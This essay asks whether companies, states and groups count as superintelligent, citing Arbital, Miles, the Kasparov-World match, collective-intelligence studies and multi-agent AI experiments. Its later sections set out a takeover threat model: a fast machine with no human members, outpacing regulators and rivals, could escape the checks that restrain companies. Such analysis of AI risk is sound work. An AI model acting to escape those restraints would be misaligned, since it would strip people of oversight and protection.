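Companies do best at work that divides into many parts. Boeing can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone, and Arbital counts this as strongly superhuman performance. Some engineers can work on the wings while others work on the landing gear, and nobody has to understand every detail of the aircraft.

On work that can't be divided among people, a company does about as well as its best employee. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. The company could find its strongest player, but advice from thousands of weaker ones would add little, and the world champion would win. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. If a company's software counts as part of the company, the Go example shows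 only what companies could do with the software of 2010.

Companies also don't think faster than their members. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains this with two terms from computer networking. Throughput is how much work a system completes in a given time, and latency is how long one piece of work takes. A company has superhuman throughput, but its latency is no better than a person's and usually much worse.

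Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 days, including 50 days of steps that must happen in order. A thousand people could do the other 950 days of work in about a day, so they would finish the project in about 51 days. A million people would still need 50 days, but a thousand people who worked ten times as fast would need only about five.

Under Arbital's definition, nobody should be able to find a systematic error in a superintelligence's predictions, and companies fail this test. Their share prices often fall after they do something foolish, which suggests that traders can see mistakes the managers missed. Some companies have run internal prediction markets, where employees bet on future events, and these might produce very good forecasts on a few subjects. Arbital suggests that most managers avoid these markets because the results are embarrassing.

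Companies also fail the corresponding test for strategy, since people can often see a better plan than the one a company is following. According to Arbital, companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and nobody knows how to pool strategic judgment the way a prediction market pools forecasts. This is plausible, but Arbital gives no data, and people tend to remember a company's blunders better than its sound decisions.

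On self-improvement, Arbital says that companies can't change how their employees' brains work, and that attempts to make a whole company think better tend to produce bureaucracy. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a post on LessWrong, argues that many organizations do improve their own thinking, because they can raise money, buy computers and pay for AI research. This argument is stronger now that AI companies use their own models to do that research, but in those companies the models improve faster than any other part.

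Companies have less unity of purpose than the machines in takeover scenarios. An executive may give up a profitable plan for fear of prison, and a lazy management may let a company decline. Arbital grants that some companies, including tobacco companies, have treated the outside world psychopathically. But their employees would presumably refuse to turn everyone, including themselves, into paperclips.

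### The best of a thousand ideas

A group can also collect suggestions from all its members and use the best one. To see how much this helps, Miles assumes that the quality of one person's idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The table gives the average quality of the best idea in groups of different sizes. In the last column, the quality of any two people's ideas has a correlation of 0.5, because people read the same books and make the same mistakes.

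| People | Best idea, if ideas are unrelated | Best idea, if ideas are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 |
| 7 billion | 228 | 190 |

Miles's simulation gives lower figures, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which fit a standard deviation closer to 10 than 20. He concludes that each tenfold increase in group size adds less than the one before, and that the group never has an idea that none of its members could have had. This holds for both sets of figures.

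Someone in the institution also has to recognize the best idea. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, an expert commentator thought move 37 of one game was a mistake, but the move more or less won AlphaGo the game. Miles argues that a company of Go players would have rejected the move even if one of them had suggested it. This limit applies where people judge ideas by looking at them. A drug company can instead test thousands of compounds and find one that no chemist would have picked. But such tests may be slow and expensive, especially for something like a rocket, if it can only be tested by launching it.

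### Kasparov versus the World

Arbital and Miles cite a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played on the internet in 1999 against anyone who wanted to vote. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes the game from the World Team's side. The game lasted from June 21 to October 22, with the sides moving on alternate days. An estimated three million people visited the site and about 5,000 voted. Four coaches aged 14 to 19 each recommended a move, and at least 90 percent of the voters saw only these recommendations. The rest used a bulletin board, where a core of 10 to 20 people became the regular analysts.

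One of the coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush, gathered this analysis and presented it to the voters, who followed her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50. At that point the World could still have drawn. Then the voters narrowly rejected the analysts' choice on moves 51 and 52, amid claims that some people were voting many times. On move 58 an email problem delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. Kasparov won in 62 moves.

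The World had already lost in theory when it advanced a pawn on move 54, so problems with voting and email don't fully explain its defeat. Krush and the bulletin board's participants had recommended that move. Another coach, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a queen move that would have drawn. The team had the right idea but failed to recognize it, which is the difficulty Miles describes.

The game is still weaker evidence against groups than it first appears. Kasparov had human advisers and a chess program, and later admitted to reading his opponents' bulletin board. The World also had grandmasters and chess programs, but it was poorly organized, with coaches working separately and most voters never seeing the analysis. If the World had moved its queen on move 54, people might now cite the game as proof that a crowd can match a champion. The game does suggest that chess ability doesn't add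 up across people the way engineering work does, since 5,000 voters would have won easily if it did.

### Do groups have a general intelligence?

Some psychologists think that groups, like people, have a general factor of intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave 40 groups of three people tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. One factor accounted for 43 percent of the variance in the groups' scores on five tasks. The first factor accounts for at least 20 percent of the variance in any five scores, even unrelated ones, so part of the 43 percent would appear even if groups had no general factor.

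The factor predicted success at checkers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52, while the members' average individual intelligence had a correlation of only 0.18. In a second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the factor accounted for 44 percent of the variance. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions, and worse if a few people did most of the talking. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, a follow-up by the same team, found a first factor of similar size in groups that met in person and those that communicated only by text.

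Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalyzed six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. In the original study, for example, the factor correlated at 0.86 with groups' scores on visual puzzles but at 0.38 with their scores on brainstorming, so it accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the first and 14 percent in the second. Crede and Howardson also suspected that some groups weren't trying. Groups that make no effort do badly at everything, so their scores would create a general factor even if there were no general ability. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data didn't support this explanation.

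*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) then combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The way members worked together was the best predictor of a group's score, and Carnegie Mellon University described it as about twice as important as individual skill. But Woolley co-wrote the paper, and others have found the factor hard to reproduce. By late 2019, researchers had collected 19 samples, seven of them from outside her circle. All the outside attempts to reproduce the factor failed at least in part, while all those from within her circle succeeded. An estimate from eight samples put the factor's correlation with later performance at 0.26, half the correlation with performance at checkers in the first study.

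*High-performing teams* cites experiments by Bates and Gupta in which the members' average IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. The group factor may therefore mostly reflect individual intelligence. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) keeps the general factor but places collective memory, attention and reasoning beneath it.

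Even if the factor is real, these results provide little evidence about firms and states. Most of the groups had two to six members, who spent a few hours on small tasks, whereas a firm may have thousands of specialists, layers of management and decades of records. The factor also measures how groups differ from one another, not how far they surpass individuals. The analysis could have produced the same factor even if every group had done worse than its best member working alone.

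### One person or organized humanity

Defenders of the comparison can object that chess, Go and conversation are tests for individual minds. Muehlhauser argued that organizations don't count as superintelligent because they aren't usually the best at tasks like composing novels and proving theorems. *Intelligence explosion in organizations* replies that we should judge an organization only by the skills its goals require, and count its computers as part of it. But by that standard a chess program is broadly intelligent too, since its only goal is to win at chess and it has the skills to do so.

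A better reply is that the result depends on which tasks are tested. Science, logistics and war matter at least as much as conversation, and no individual can compete with an institution at any of them. Nobody could run a particle accelerator, keep a city supplied with food or invade a country alone. If the tests consisted mainly of such tasks, individuals would seem to have only narrow abilities, such as skill at board games.

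This reply is right that the choice of tests favors individuals, but that doesn't make institutions superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. "Virtually all domains of interest" has to include many tasks that one mind does by itself, and for those an institution can usually do no better than find the right person. The verdict also depends heavily on whom a superintelligence has to surpass. Bostrom's general definition refers only to human performance, while his definition of *collective* superintelligence refers to any current cognitive system, which includes companies and states.

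| System | Against the best individuals | Against organized humanity |
|---|---|---|
| A large company or a state | far ahead at work that divides, about level at much of the rest | behind |
| One copy of a machine that greatly outperforms any person at everything | superintelligent | ahead at some tasks, behind at large projects |
| A machine that greatly outperforms all organizations at everything | superintelligent | superintelligent |

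The machine in the middle row would be less powerful than it sounds. Suppose an airliner takes 10,000 engineer-years to design. A company with 2,000 engineers could do it in five years if the work divided perfectly. A machine that did the work of a superb engineer 100 times as fast would far outperform any individual engineer, but working alone, it would need a century to design the airliner.

A forecaster who predicts superintelligence soon because machines will soon surpass every individual shouldn't assume that such a machine could defeat organized humanity. The opposite mistake is to call companies superintelligent because they surpass individuals at some things, and then conclude that a machine able to outperform all companies together would be no harder to live with than companies are.

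### What humanity's survival shows

Powerful companies have existed for centuries without wiping out humanity. Katja Grace has argued that this is a reason to doubt the usual case for AI risk. It is evidence against the idea that any capable agent whose goals differ from humanity's will destroy humanity. How far this evidence applies to machines depends on why humanity has survived companies.

Arbital's answer is mostly that companies are made up of people and surrounded by similar institutions. An employee can refuse an order, and a court can punish the executive who gave it. Rivals and governments are about as intelligent as the company and think at the same speed. Miles adds that companies react slowly enough for governments to keep up at least sometimes. A machine could lack all these restraints if it had no human members, thought much faster than regulators and was far ahead of its rivals.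 The record of companies would be more relevant if several machines of similar ability kept one another in check, or if a machine still needed human cooperation.

States are a less comforting precedent. The most powerful governments are larger than any company and have built nuclear arsenals that they apparently came close to using several times. Some governments have caused enormous disasters without nuclear weapons. Human survival is also flawed evidence that institutions are safe, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

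Someone deciding how to divide money or political effort between the dangers of companies and of superintelligent machines has to compare them, and can think that companies are the more urgent problem without thinking that the machines are safe. Arbital is therefore too strict when it calls it "derailing" to say that companies are the real danger without first showing that superintelligent machines are harmless or improbable.

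### Teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents could escape several of the limits on companies. A company that wants another excellent engineer has to find or train one, but developers can run as many copies of an AI agent as their computers allow. They can also run each copy at a higher speed than human thought. In the airliner example, 20 copies of the machine would take five years, the same as the company, and 200 would take six months if the work still divided perfectly.

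Experiments suggest that combining AI agents into a team often doesn't improve performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On financial analysis, where agents could research different sources at the same time, a team with a coordinator raised the average score by 81 percent, from 0.349 to 0.631. On planning tasks set in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent.

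One of the Minecraft tasks shows why. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to craft the wall, although only the third job was necessary. Teams also tended to do worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks.

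Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total budget, so each team member had a smaller budget than a single agent. This is the right way to test whether dividing the work helps, but it is a less direct test of what a company could do by paying for a thousand more agents, which is the possibility that matters for superintelligence. The models in the study are also old by the standards of late 2026.

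Communication is one reason that adding agents might not help much. If every agent talks to every other, a team of 10 has 45 pairs and a team of 100 has 4,950. *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on software projects, warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that efficiency doesn't rise linearly with the number of agents, and that a more structured way of working helps by limiting coordination overhead.

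Copying can reduce some of this coordination work in a way that no human organization can. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye et al., 2026) reports that existing teams of agents often take longer than a single agent, partly because each worker has to explore the project again and somebody has to reconcile results that don't fit together. Its system starts each worker as a copy of the coordinator's session, with the information the coordinator has gathered, and gives all the workers shared conventions in advance. It finished tasks 2.6 times as fast on average as Anthropic's Claude Code. A manager who could give every new employee a complete memory of the project would have a similar advantage. But a 2.6-fold speedup is much smaller than the gains people imagine from thousands of copies working as one.

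Copies also have a weakness in that their ideas are more alike than those of a varied group of people. If the copies' ideas have a correlation of 0.9 in Miles's model, since they all come from the same network, the best of a thousand ideas averages about 120, compared with 146 for people whose ideas have a correlation of 0.5. The copies would still do better if their individual ideas were good enough, and developers could mix different models to get more variety. Adding copies of one judge wouldn't help a team recognize a good move that the judge had misjudged.

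These experiments compare teams of agents with single agents, not with companies. To find out whether a team surpasses organized humanity, somebody would have to give the team a project that takes a company years and compare its results with the company's.
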